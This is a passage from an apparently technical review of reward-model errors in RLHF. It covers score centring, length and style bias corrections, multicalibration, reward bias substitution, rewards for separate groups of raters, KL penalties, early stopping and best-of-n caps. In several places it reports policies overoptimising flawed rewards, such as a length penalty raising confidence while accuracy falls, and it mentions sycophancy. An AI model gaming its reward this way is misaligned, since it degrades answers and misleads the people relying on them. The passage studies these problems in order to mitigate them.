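It reports within-prompt accuracy separately. Random selection would achieve the average of the whole pool, and sorting by the labels themselves gives the highest possible value. Like Landesberg, it resamples whole prompts to calculate uncertainty.

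The researchers used this protocol to test whether supervision on the level helps. They trained three versions of a reward model that differed only in this supervision, using 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset than HelpSteer2, with four responses per prompt rated from 0 to 4. One version learned from each prompt's correct mean rating, another learned from mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and the third had no term for the mean. All three learned from the same differences within prompts. The researchers trained each version five times with different random seeds.

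The results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, selecting 30% of the responses to 1,123 new prompts, were:

| Mean ratings in training | Within-prompt accuracy | Mean rating of selected responses | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.753 | 3.345 | 52% |
| Shuffled | 0.747 | 3.234 | 40% |
| Omitted | 0.761 | 3.226 | 39% |

Random selection would give an average rating of 2.850, and perfect selection 3.808. The model trained on correct means chose responses that were rated 0.118 points higher than those chosen by the model without means, with a 95% interval from 0.072 to 0.160. Its advantage over the shuffled version was 0.111 points. Both advantages appeared in every seed, and also in models with 0.6 billion parameters, where they were 0.095 and 0.122 points. The model trained on correct means was slightly less accurate within prompts than the model without means,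 so a developer who chose between the two by within-prompt accuracy would pick the worse one for a filter.

This is strong evidence that the level matters, because the three versions differ only in how they treat the mean. In a further experiment on pairs from HelpSteer2, regression with correct means selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those selected by an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But regression without means was also 0.120 points ahead of Bradley-Terry, so the level explains only about a third of the advantage.

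Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested Peng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model on 378 other HelpSteer prompts. The responses it selected had a mean rating of 3.24, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for six established reward models of similar size. Training on satisfaction labels therefore gave no clear advantage on this test, though paid annotators may value different things from the users who supplied those labels.

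### Why subtracting the level can harm selection

On the same 378 prompts, reference centring lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six established reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The rating fell at every selection rate from 10% to 70%. With two proprietary language models as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

The change in the selection's mean quality equals the share of responses that centring replaces, times the difference in quality between the new responses and those they displace. For the worst-affected model, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, centring replaced half of the selection. The new responses had a mean rating of 2.65 and the displaced ones 3.31, so the selection's mean rating fell by 0.33. Centring moved places in the selection from prompts with mostly good candidates to prompts with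 mostly poor ones.

Three of the six models were trained only on comparisons within prompts, but they still lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as most of the models trained on absolute ratings. Their levels therefore contained useful information, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues had suspected.

Two other datasets gave similar results. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow precise instructions. Centring lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On about half of IFEval's 541 prompts, all six candidates passed or all six failed, so a filter could gain there only by choosing the right prompts. On RoSE, a dataset of news summaries, centring clearly lowered quality for four of the six models and raised it negligibly for one.

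Noise in the references' mean scores explains some of the loss but probably not all of it. When the researchers centred each score on other rated responses to the same prompt, the loss shrank as the number of responses grew. Extrapolated to an unlimited number of responses, the loss was still 0.10 to 0.17 points. Using different language models to write the references changed the size of the loss, but centring still reduced quality on average.

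#### When the loss outweighs the benefit

Subtraction removes both the offset and the real differences in average quality between prompts. It still helps policy training, which works without those differences because a policy has to answer every prompt it receives. It harms these filters because they use the differences to choose between prompts.

Whether a filter is better off with the raw scores depends on how large the offsets are. Suppose quality is normally distributed with 26% of its variance between prompts, the offsets are independent of quality, and the reward model is perfect within prompts. Selecting the top 30% then gives:

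| Scores used for selection | Mean quality, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Correct scores | 1.16 |
| Centred scores | 1.00 |
| Raw scores, offsets as variable as real quality between prompts | 1.03 |
| Raw scores, offsets with four times that variance | 0.81 |

In this model, centring helps only if the variance of the offsets exceeds $1/(1-\rho)$ times the variance of real quality between prompts, where $\rho$ is the share of quality variance that lies between prompts. For $\rho = 0.26$, the factor is 1.35. If all prompts had equally good answers, any offset would make centring the better choice. When answer quality differs between prompts, errors in the within-prompt scores favour keeping the raw scores.

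Measurements show that both situations can occur. On HelpSteer, 26% of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts, compared with 45% to 65% for the 18 reward models and judges that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. Part of this gap comes from noise in the human ratings. Correcting for it raises the human share to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable the raters were. On HelpSteer2, the human share is close to zero, while the shares for the six main reward models are 34% to 64%.

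By the arithmetic above, centring would probably help a filter meant to match ratings like HelpSteer2's, but the researchers did not include that dataset in their selection tests. HelpSteer2's raters graded the responses to a prompt one after another, which may have led them to grade each response relative to the other. The dataset also used different raters and sources of responses, so the reason for the low share is uncertain. Developers first need to decide whether their goal treats a good answer to one prompt as better than a good answer to another.

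One compromise is to subtract only part of the level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the amount on half of the HelpSteer prompts and found that subtracting nothing was almost always best. They also fitted separate weights for the centred score and the reference mean. This changed the rating of the selected responses by between −0.011 and 0.018 points, with no clear improvement over raw scores.

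### Thresholds and training on the selected data

Even when the level of a reward model's scores is useful, a threshold set on one dataset may not suit another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but for five of the six reward models they kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Developers who want a fixed number of responses should select the highest-scoring fraction of each new pool. Those who need a fixed standard of quality should check the threshold against new labels whenever the source of prompts or responses changes.

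It is also unclear how much a policy gains from training on better-selected data. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used DPO to train a language model on data filtered by raw scores and, separately, by centred scores. The two selections overlapped little, yet the resulting policies each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model. The two judges were so inconsistent that the experiment could have missed a real difference. When the answers swapped places, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other on 8% to 12%.

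## Correcting errors between kinds of response and groups of raters

Centring can't repair a response-group bias, because it subtracts the same number from every response to a prompt. In the earlier bullet-point example, centring moves bulleted answers from 0.4 to 0.45 and paragraphs from −0.1 to −0.05, so bulleted answers still lead by 0.5. To repair the bias, developers have to change the gap between responses to the same prompt, so they need to know which responses have the feature and how much of the gap reflects real quality.

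### Balancing and reweighting the preference data

Some of the bias toward longer responses comes from the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that raters chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this imbalance.

Developers can balance the data by weighting the pairs. If the longer response wins 60 of 100 pairs, a weight of 0.83 on those pairs and 1.25 on the other 40 gives each side a total weight of about 50. A reward model that looked only at length would then learn a gap of zero instead of 0.41 points. This method requires only a word count, but it assumes that length has no value. If longer answers are in fact better in 55% of the pairs, the longer side should have a total weight of 55, and developers need an outside judgement of quality to establish that percentage.

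Balancing gives the same weight to every pair that the longer response won. Wang and colleagues' method, patterning, gives each pair its own weight. They start from a trained reward model and sample many slightly different versions of its parameters that fit the training data about as well. Across these versions, they measure whether the loss on a training pair rises and falls with the loss on a set of test pairs. If it does, giving the training pair more weight should lower the test loss. The weight of pair $j$ is

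$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j,$$

where $\hat\chi$ contains the estimated effect of each training pair on each test loss, $d\mu$ is the change in test losses that the researchers want, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ finds the smallest reweighting that should produce this change.

The test pairs came from RM-Bench. In its easy pairs, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one, and the reverse is true in its hard pairs. The researchers aimed to raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the training pairs that received negative weights, about 5% of the 74,508.

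They then retrained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The reward model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers. The pooled result also conceals large differences between kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Easy minus hard accuracy before | After |
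|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 points | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| Harmful requests to refuse | 2.2 | −7.0 |
| Harmless requests to answer | 21.4 | −36.9 |

The reweighting removed the style gap in chat, left it unchanged in code, and reversed it on harmless requests that sound dangerous. On those requests, accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this collapse to 2,112 training pairs in which raters rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained, the fall in accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on hard pairs remained. This is good evidence for their explanation because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

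Separate targets for each kind of prompt also prevented the collapse, but the gain on hard pairs was 10.2 points instead of 14.2, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

Patterning needs a lot of computation and test pairs with known correct answers and controlled style. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, although the same weights worked on smaller and larger models of the same family. But on a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. They evaluated the reward models' accuracy but did not evaluate policies trained with them.

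### Subtracting a fitted effect of length or style

Developers can also correct a finished reward model. They estimate how much the score rises with a feature $\phi$, such as length, and subtract that amount:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat g\,\phi(x,y).$$

The slope $\hat g$ can be badly wrong if it is fitted to responses pooled across prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 3 and 4, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 1 and 2. Within each prompt, 100 extra tokens add one point. A line fitted to all four answers has a slope of −0.6 points per 100 tokens, because the prompt with longer answers has lower scores. Subtracting this slope adds 0.6 points per 100 tokens, so the length bias grows from 1 to 1.6. Lamparth and colleagues recommend fitting the slope to each response's deviations from its prompt's average length and score. This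 removes the effect of prompt offsets and gives the correct slope of 1.

They found the same problem when they re-tested Huang and colleagues' published length correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average pooled correlation between score and length, ignoring sign, from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now had negative correlations, and three of these were larger in magnitude than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models had positive correlations after the correction, and the correlations for the same four had increased. When the researchers selected answers by best-of-n, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case.

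Part of the slope can also reflect real improvement in the answers. If 100 extra tokens improve an answer by 0.5 points and the reward model adds 0.8, the score is 0.3 too high. Subtracting the whole 0.8 makes it 0.5 too low. Developers who have outside grades $h$ on the same scale can avoid this by fitting the slope to the error $r-h$ instead of to the score.

A single slope, even one that is correct on average, misscores answers when a feature's value depends on context. In the earlier example of answer length in two contexts, subtracting the learned lead of 0.66 points would reduce the error in the rare context from 1.51 to 0.85 but increase it in the common one from 0.44 to 1.10. Using a separate slope for each context would correct both errors, if developers can identify the context and have enough ratings from each.

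Lamparth and colleagues suggest a way to find out why a correction lowers true reward. Developers subtract only part of the feature's fitted effect, optimise against the corrected reward and measure true reward again. If a partial correction helps, the full one was too strong. If no amount of correction helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

### Training that separates the feature from quality

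Instead of estimating the feature's effect afterwards, developers can discourage the reward model from learning it. One way is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature. If half the labels favour each answer, the loss for a score gap $d$ is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d),$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(d)-\tfrac12$. The loss is lowest at $d=0$, so training pulls the two scores together. According to Wang and colleagues, Moya and colleagues proved in a simplified model that ties reduce reliance on spurious features without weakening what the model learns about real quality. Someone still has to write answers that are truly tied. A bulleted version of a legal argument may have lost the connections between its steps.

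Lamparth and colleagues describe a method by Liu and colleagues that pairs an answer to the prompt with an answer written for a different prompt, and always labels the relevant one as better. The same answer can be labelled better for its own prompt and worse for another, so its formatting can't explain the labels. The extra pairs need no human ratings. They teach the reward model about relevance, but not how much formatting should count when both answers are relevant.

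Chen and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs so that one isolates the effect of length. SteerRM, another method that Wang and colleagues discuss, requires no retraining. It suppresses internal features associated with Markdown while the reward model scores an answer. Its best gain on RM-Bench's hard pairs was 10.3 points, or 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench to find the features. This is close to patterning's 14.2 points, though the two methods used different reward models.

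### Multicalibration

These methods all require developers to suspect a particular feature. Multicalibration algorithms search a collection of groups for the largest remaining error, correct it and search again. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe the basic version. For each group $g$ and predicted value $v$, it calculates

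$$\Pr(f=v,\; g)\,(v-u)^2,$$

where $f$ is the prediction and $u$ is the observed frequency of the outcome in that cell. It replaces $v$ with $u$ in the cell where this quantity is largest. The average squared error of the predictions then falls by exactly the same amount.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 test pairs, each with a bulleted answer and a paragraph answer, and $f$ is the predicted chance that raters choose the bulleted one. In 400 of the pairs, $f$ is 0.70, and raters chose the bulleted answer in 280 of them, or 70%. But 100 of these 400 pairs have medical prompts, and raters chose the bulleted answer in only 45 of those. They chose it in 235 of the other 300, or 78%.

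The update changes the prediction for the 100 medical pairs from 0.70 to 0.45, which lowers the average squared error by $0.1 \times 0.25^2 = 0.00625$. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the bulleted answer's lead goes from 0.85 to −0.20, so the preferred answer changes. This exposes the error in the 0.70 prediction for the other 300 pairs. The next update raises that prediction to 0.78, lowering the average squared error by another 0.0021. The algorithm continues until the error in every group is below a tolerance.

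A small overall tolerance can allow large errors in rare groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, Fedorova and colleagues' definition gives no guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of inputs.

Correcting pairs separately can also create a cycle of preferences, which a reward model cannot represent because it gives each answer a single score. For example, a medical prompt might have a bulleted answer A that scores 0.85 and two paragraph answers, B and C, that score 0 and 0.20. The update above makes B beat A. Answer A still beats C, because the prediction for that pair is 0.66, outside the corrected band. C also still beats B, so best-of-n has no winner among the three.

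Developers can avoid cycles by correcting the absolute scores of individual responses, but they need outside grades for every combination of group and score band. They should shift the scores in each combination by the average error there, because replacing them with a single value would leave those responses tied.

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to list groups in advance. The algorithm, from Meta, takes a table of features, such as topic and length, adds the current prediction as another feature, and fits decision trees to yes-or-no outcomes. Because a tree can split on both topic and prediction, it can find a cell such as "medical, with a prediction near 0.70" by itself. Correcting one cell can introduce errors in others, so the algorithm repeats the process with the new predictions until the loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't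 reduce that loss, it keeps the original predictions.

This method did significantly better than a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 production models. In a separate comparison of more than 120 models, it improved calibration error for 86% and a measure of ranking quality for 77%. It did not improve ranking quality for the other 23%, which would matter for best-of-n.

None of this evidence comes from reward models used in RLHF. Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether a language model's answers were false or unsafe, and deliberately never used the corrected predictions as a reward. They found that the choice of groups matters. Among computer-security answers with predictions of 70% to 80%, the average prediction was 76% and the accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was only 50% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 91% otherwise. Adding groups based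 on the reasoning reduced squared error by 4.5% to 15% compared with topic groups alone. It is unknown whether such corrections would remain accurate under optimisation, because a policy may move into cells where the auditor had few labels.

The remedies differ in the information they require:

| Remedy | Feature or group labels | Outside judgements of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | On the training pairs | None if the feature has no value |
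| Patterning | On the test pairs | Correct answers for the test pairs |
| Subtracting a slope | On every response scored | Grades, to find out how much to subtract |
| Adding ties | Known when writing the pairs | Assurance that the answers are equally good |
| Multicalibration | On every response or pair scored | Raters' choices or grades in every cell |

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

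A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make the policy worse, because optimisation shifts towards a feature correlated with the one corrected. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They demonstrated it by using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs at each setting. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

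Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues' plausible explanation is that expressions of doubt take up words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But the experiment doesn't show that redirected optimisation caused the whole fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may leave less room to work towards a fact. The penalty was also fixed rather than based on an estimate of the reward model's length bias, so it may have been too large.

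Features are often correlated, but penalising one doesn't guarantee that a model will shift to another. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, but measured sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

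#### Why a test on fixed responses can't detect it

Lamparth and colleagues analyse the problem in a model with three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the reward model adds up all three. Under the reference policy, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Length has correlation $\rho_c$ with confidence and $\rho_q$ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With normal distributions, the KL-penalised optimum moves each feature's mean in proportion to its covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the means by

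$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_c}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_q}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, four reference policies give four different outcomes:

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
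| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

When $\rho_c$ is −0.5, the original reward raises confidence by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.5 through length, because longer answers are less confident. The correction removes only the decrease, so confidence rises by 1 instead of 0.5.

The impossibility proof follows from this model by changing only the reference policy and keeping the test responses, both reward models and the true reward fixed. Any benchmark score calculated from the test responses, including accuracy, win rate and correlation with the true reward, is then the same in all four cases. Such a score therefore cannot distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, however many of these statistics it combines.

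The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that benchmarks are usually uninformative. It also requires the audit distribution to differ from the reference policy's responses. An auditor who sampled from the reference policy could in principle reweight those responses by the exponential of their scores to estimate what the optimal policy would do. With strong optimisation, though, the estimate would depend on a few rare responses that the sample might not contain.

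#### What is sufficient, and what it leaves to practitioners

Their remedy is to optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compare the two policies' true reward and average level of every other unwanted feature. These measurements are enough to identify the outcome because they define it, so the proof is short. Most of the difficulty is in making the measurements.

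Developers still need a measure of true reward, such as expert grades, on the policies' own responses, and a complete list of unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but concede that doing so can rule out substitution only among the features measured. Longer lists also produce more false alarms.

The classification also makes strong simplifications. It treats each feature as either spurious or relevant to quality, whereas length is usually both. It compares only averages, so it would not detect a policy that became overconfident on medical questions and underconfident on coding ones. It also counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even if the change is helpful. If longer answers were more confident instead of less, removing the length bias would also reduce excess confidence, but the classification would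 still count this as redirection.

For practical tests, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n or a short training run with at least two reference policies from different model families. They also advise reporting the overall size of the scores before and after a correction. In one of their calculated examples, subtracting a feature raises the variance of the scores from 1.25 to 2. With the same $\beta$, the policy then moves as if developers had cut the penalty by about a fifth, and evaluators could mistake this change for an effect of the correction itself.

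They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify success by this standard. Five showed true reward falling in some setting, two of them only in Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test. Another 12 reported that true reward improved after optimisation but didn't track the other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure true reward after optimisation. This is a serious gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that those corrections failed.

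### One reward or several for groups of raters

When raters disagree, developers can fit one reward or several. Suppose 70% of the people asking for a recipe are experienced cooks and 30% are beginners. Both groups choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values:

| Response | Experienced cooks | Beginners | Average value | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short recipe | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
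| Short recipe with notes | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Full recipe | −1 | 2 | −0.1 | 0 |

A single pooled reward, fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of responses, scores the short recipe slightly highest. Best-of-n would therefore return the short recipe to everyone, including the beginners who like it least. The recipe with notes has a higher average value, but the pooled reward ranks responses by Borda count, which measures how often each response is preferred to the others and not by how much.

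With a separate reward for each group, experienced cooks get their favourite, the short recipe, beginners get theirs, the full one, and each group gets a value of 2. Developers need to know who made each training comparison and which group each user belongs to. If they put a share $e$ of each group's users in the wrong group, the average value is $2-3.3e$. If they misplace more than about 30% of users, giving everyone the recipe with notes would be better. Separate rewards also divide the data, so only 300 of 1,000 comparisons would inform the beginners' reward.

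Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's distributional preference learning predicts a distribution of scores for each response. In the ideal case, it would give the short recipe a 70% chance of a value of 2 and a 30% chance of −2, and give the recipe with notes a value of 1 with certainty. This reveals the disagreement without group labels, although it doesn't identify who disagrees. A cautious developer could choose the response with the highest 10th-percentile score, which is the recipe with notes. But if beginners were only 5% of users, the short recipe's 10th-percentile score would be 2, and the developer would choose it despite beginners' low scores.

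*MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), protects small groups too. It infers groups of raters from their choices, fits a reward $r_g$ to each group, and trains the policy to maximise

$$\min_g\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}].$$

If we ignore the KL penalty, the best policy here always gives the recipe with notes, because that response's lowest value is 1, compared with −2 for the short recipe and −1 for the full one. The drawback is that a very small or badly measured group can determine the policy for everyone.

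Max-min also depends on absolute reward values, but compares them between groups instead of prompts. Adding 4 points to all the beginners' scores leaves their predicted choices unchanged, but raises the short recipe's lowest group score to 2, so max-min now selects it. Subtracting each group's mean score for the reference policy's responses removes this arbitrary offset. Max-min then maximises the gain of whichever group gains least over the reference policy. The scale of each group's scores is still uncertain, because more consistent choices produce larger score gaps.

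### Noise and real conflict

Some apparent disagreement between groups is statistical error. If the beginners' reward is based on 30 comparisons, more ratings may change it substantially, so it is sensible to pull it towards the pooled reward until more are collected. Developers can check for noise by showing the same pairs to the same raters twice. If raters contradict themselves, much of the difference between groups may be noise, but if each group is consistent and the groups still differ, the disagreement is probably real.

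Even experts can have real disagreements. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses using the same rubric. Their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their explanations in interviews showed that the consistent differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks. Averaging their ratings would reduce noise, but the result might represent none of the three frameworks.

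Calibration can describe such a conflict accurately without settling it. Suppose the recipe with notes isn't available, and the pooled data show that 67% of raters prefer the short recipe to the full one. Calibrating within groups replaces this figure with 95% for experienced cooks and 2% for beginners. Both figures are correct, and more labels would only make them more precise. If everyone has to get the same recipe, the choice depends on whether the developers want to satisfy the majority, raise average satisfaction or protect the group that loses most.

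## Limiting optimisation and checking the reward model during training

Some error remains after every correction. Developers can limit the damage by optimising less hard or by giving uncertain scores less influence. They also need new labels during training, because the policy keeps producing responses that earlier audits did not cover.

### A larger KL penalty

The same penalty weight $\beta$ applies to all prompts, so a larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of correct scores as well as wrong ones.

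Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer with a true reward of 0 on 69% of occasions, a good answer with a true reward of 1 on 30%, and a bad answer with a true reward of −1 on the last 1%. On coding prompts, the reward model scores all three correctly. On medical prompts, which make up a tenth of the total, it gives the bad answer a score of 2. The optimal policy then has these true rewards:

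| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Coding | Medical | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 0.28 | 0.94 | −0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −0.66 | 0.82 |

A developer who chose $\beta$ to maximise average true reward would set it to about 0.28. That limit is too loose for medical prompts, where answers become worse than before training, and slightly too tight for coding. Using 0.65 for medical prompts and 0.2 for coding would raise the average to 0.94. Medical answers would still reach only 0.51, compared with 0.98 if the reward model had scored them correctly, so a tighter limit is a poor substitute for fixing the error.

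A penalty strong enough to stop overoptimisation can also hurt the policy's performance when the error isn't confined to one group. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold reward model, but flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With a single reward model and PPO, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which significantly lowered the policy's final gold score. If the error is heavy-tailed, no penalty weight is sure to prevent overoptimisation.

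### Early stopping

Developers can stop training when further optimisation might do harm, instead of choosing a penalty in advance. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. They describe each policy by a vector $\eta$ that lists how often it takes each action in each situation. The policy's average reward $J$ is then the dot product of $\eta$ and a vector $R$ of rewards, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies.

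Suppose the true reward points at most an angle $\theta$ away from the proxy. If training moves the policy at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction, the true reward is certain to rise as long as $\varphi + \theta$ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. The proxy reward rises by $\|R\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance, so developers can observe $\cos\varphi$. They should stop at the first step where

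$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R\|.$$

Here $J$ and $R$ refer to the proxy, leaving out any part of $R$ that no policy can affect. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy rises at less than half its fastest possible rate. The rate falls during training because the policy reaches limits, such as probabilities that can't go below zero, and can no longer move straight in the proxy's direction.

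Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated decision problems, such as finding a path across a grid. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it, but the rule made the policies lose between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They lost this reward because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most of them would still rise.

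The guarantee fails if $\theta$ is too small, and it covers only the average. If a reward model is correct on 90% of equally common prompts and its scores are unrelated to quality on the other 10%, with the same spread throughout, the overall angle is only about 26 degrees, but the angle on the bad prompts alone is 90 degrees. Stopping based on the overall angle protects the average true reward while letting true reward on the bad prompts deteriorate. Estimating $\eta$ for a language model would also be noisy and computationally demanding, so in practice developers have to track labelled true reward in each group instead.

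### A smaller n in best-of-n

Using a smaller $n$ in best-of-n is equivalent to stopping training early. In the example above, best-of-8 gives a true reward of 0.94 on coding prompts and 0.79 on medical ones. Best-of-64 raises the coding reward to 1.00 but lowers the medical reward to 0.05, because nearly half the medical batches then contain a bad answer with a reward-model score of 2.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how to find a safe $n$ from labelled responses. They rank the responses to each prompt by score and plot average true utility against rank. If $Q(u)$ is the average utility at quantile $u$, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest, best-of-n has an expected utility of

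$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is the density of the winner's quantile, and it moves towards 1 as $n$ grows. One more candidate changes the result by

$$V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is the chance that the first $n$ candidates all fall below quantile $u$ and the next one lands above it. If $Q$ never falls, no term is negative, so a larger $n$ can't hurt. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V_n$ either does the same or moves in only one direction, and developers can stop at the first $n$ where adding another candidate doesn't increase $V_n$. The curve depends only on ranks, so prompt offsets and differences in scale don't affect it.

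To decide from the curve when to cap $n$, the researchers calculate the tail excess, which is the average utility of the top-scoring responses minus the average utility of all responses. If the tail excess is negative on one half of the data, they choose a cap from that half and test it on the other half.

They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt and taking the top four as the slice. The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness was highest at $n=2$ and 5.9 percentage points lower at $n=32$. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, choosing a program at random gave better results than best-of-$n$ at every larger $n$, and best-of-32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 points worse than random.

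Compared with always using best-of-32, the caps gained 9.2 points on average across those six combinations and 0.85 points across all 65. The six account for essentially all of the overall gain (9.2 × 6 / 65 ≈ 0.85). A softer rule, which picks a response at random but favours high-ranked ones, gained almost as much on both measures.

The tail excess predicted very well where a cap would help, but ordinary rank accuracy did about as well. This comparison is weak because a cap had a clear benefit in only nine of the 130 tests. A better reason to use the curve is that it shows which values of $n$ are unsafe. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where scores were noisier for worse responses, response quality fell as $n$ grew even though the reward model had a rank accuracy of 83%.

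The tail excess depends heavily on the width of the slice. In the medical example, the top eighth of responses is mostly good answers and has a tail excess of +0.55, so the trigger would not fire even though best-of-32 is already well past its peak. The top 1% has a tail excess of −1.29. A slice of roughly $1/n$ is sensible, and a pool of 32 labelled responses per prompt can't establish that best-of-100 is safe. Auditors should also draw the curve separately for each group, because pooling code with four healthy tasks could hide the downturn.

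Changing the reward model's input can also cause problems. When a Tulu reward model received answers to mathematics problems without the questions, the best $n$ fell from 64 to 4, and correctness dropped by 6 points between $n=4$ and $n=256$. Replacing the question with a masked one, in the usual chat format, produced no significant drop. The change of format may have mattered more than the missing question, so the test is worth repeating after any change to the prompt template.

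### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response. If the members disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, and developers can use the disagreement to lower the reward. Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

$$R_{\mathrm{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\mathrm{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\mathrm{unc}} = R_{\mathrm{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\mathrm{mean}})^2.$$

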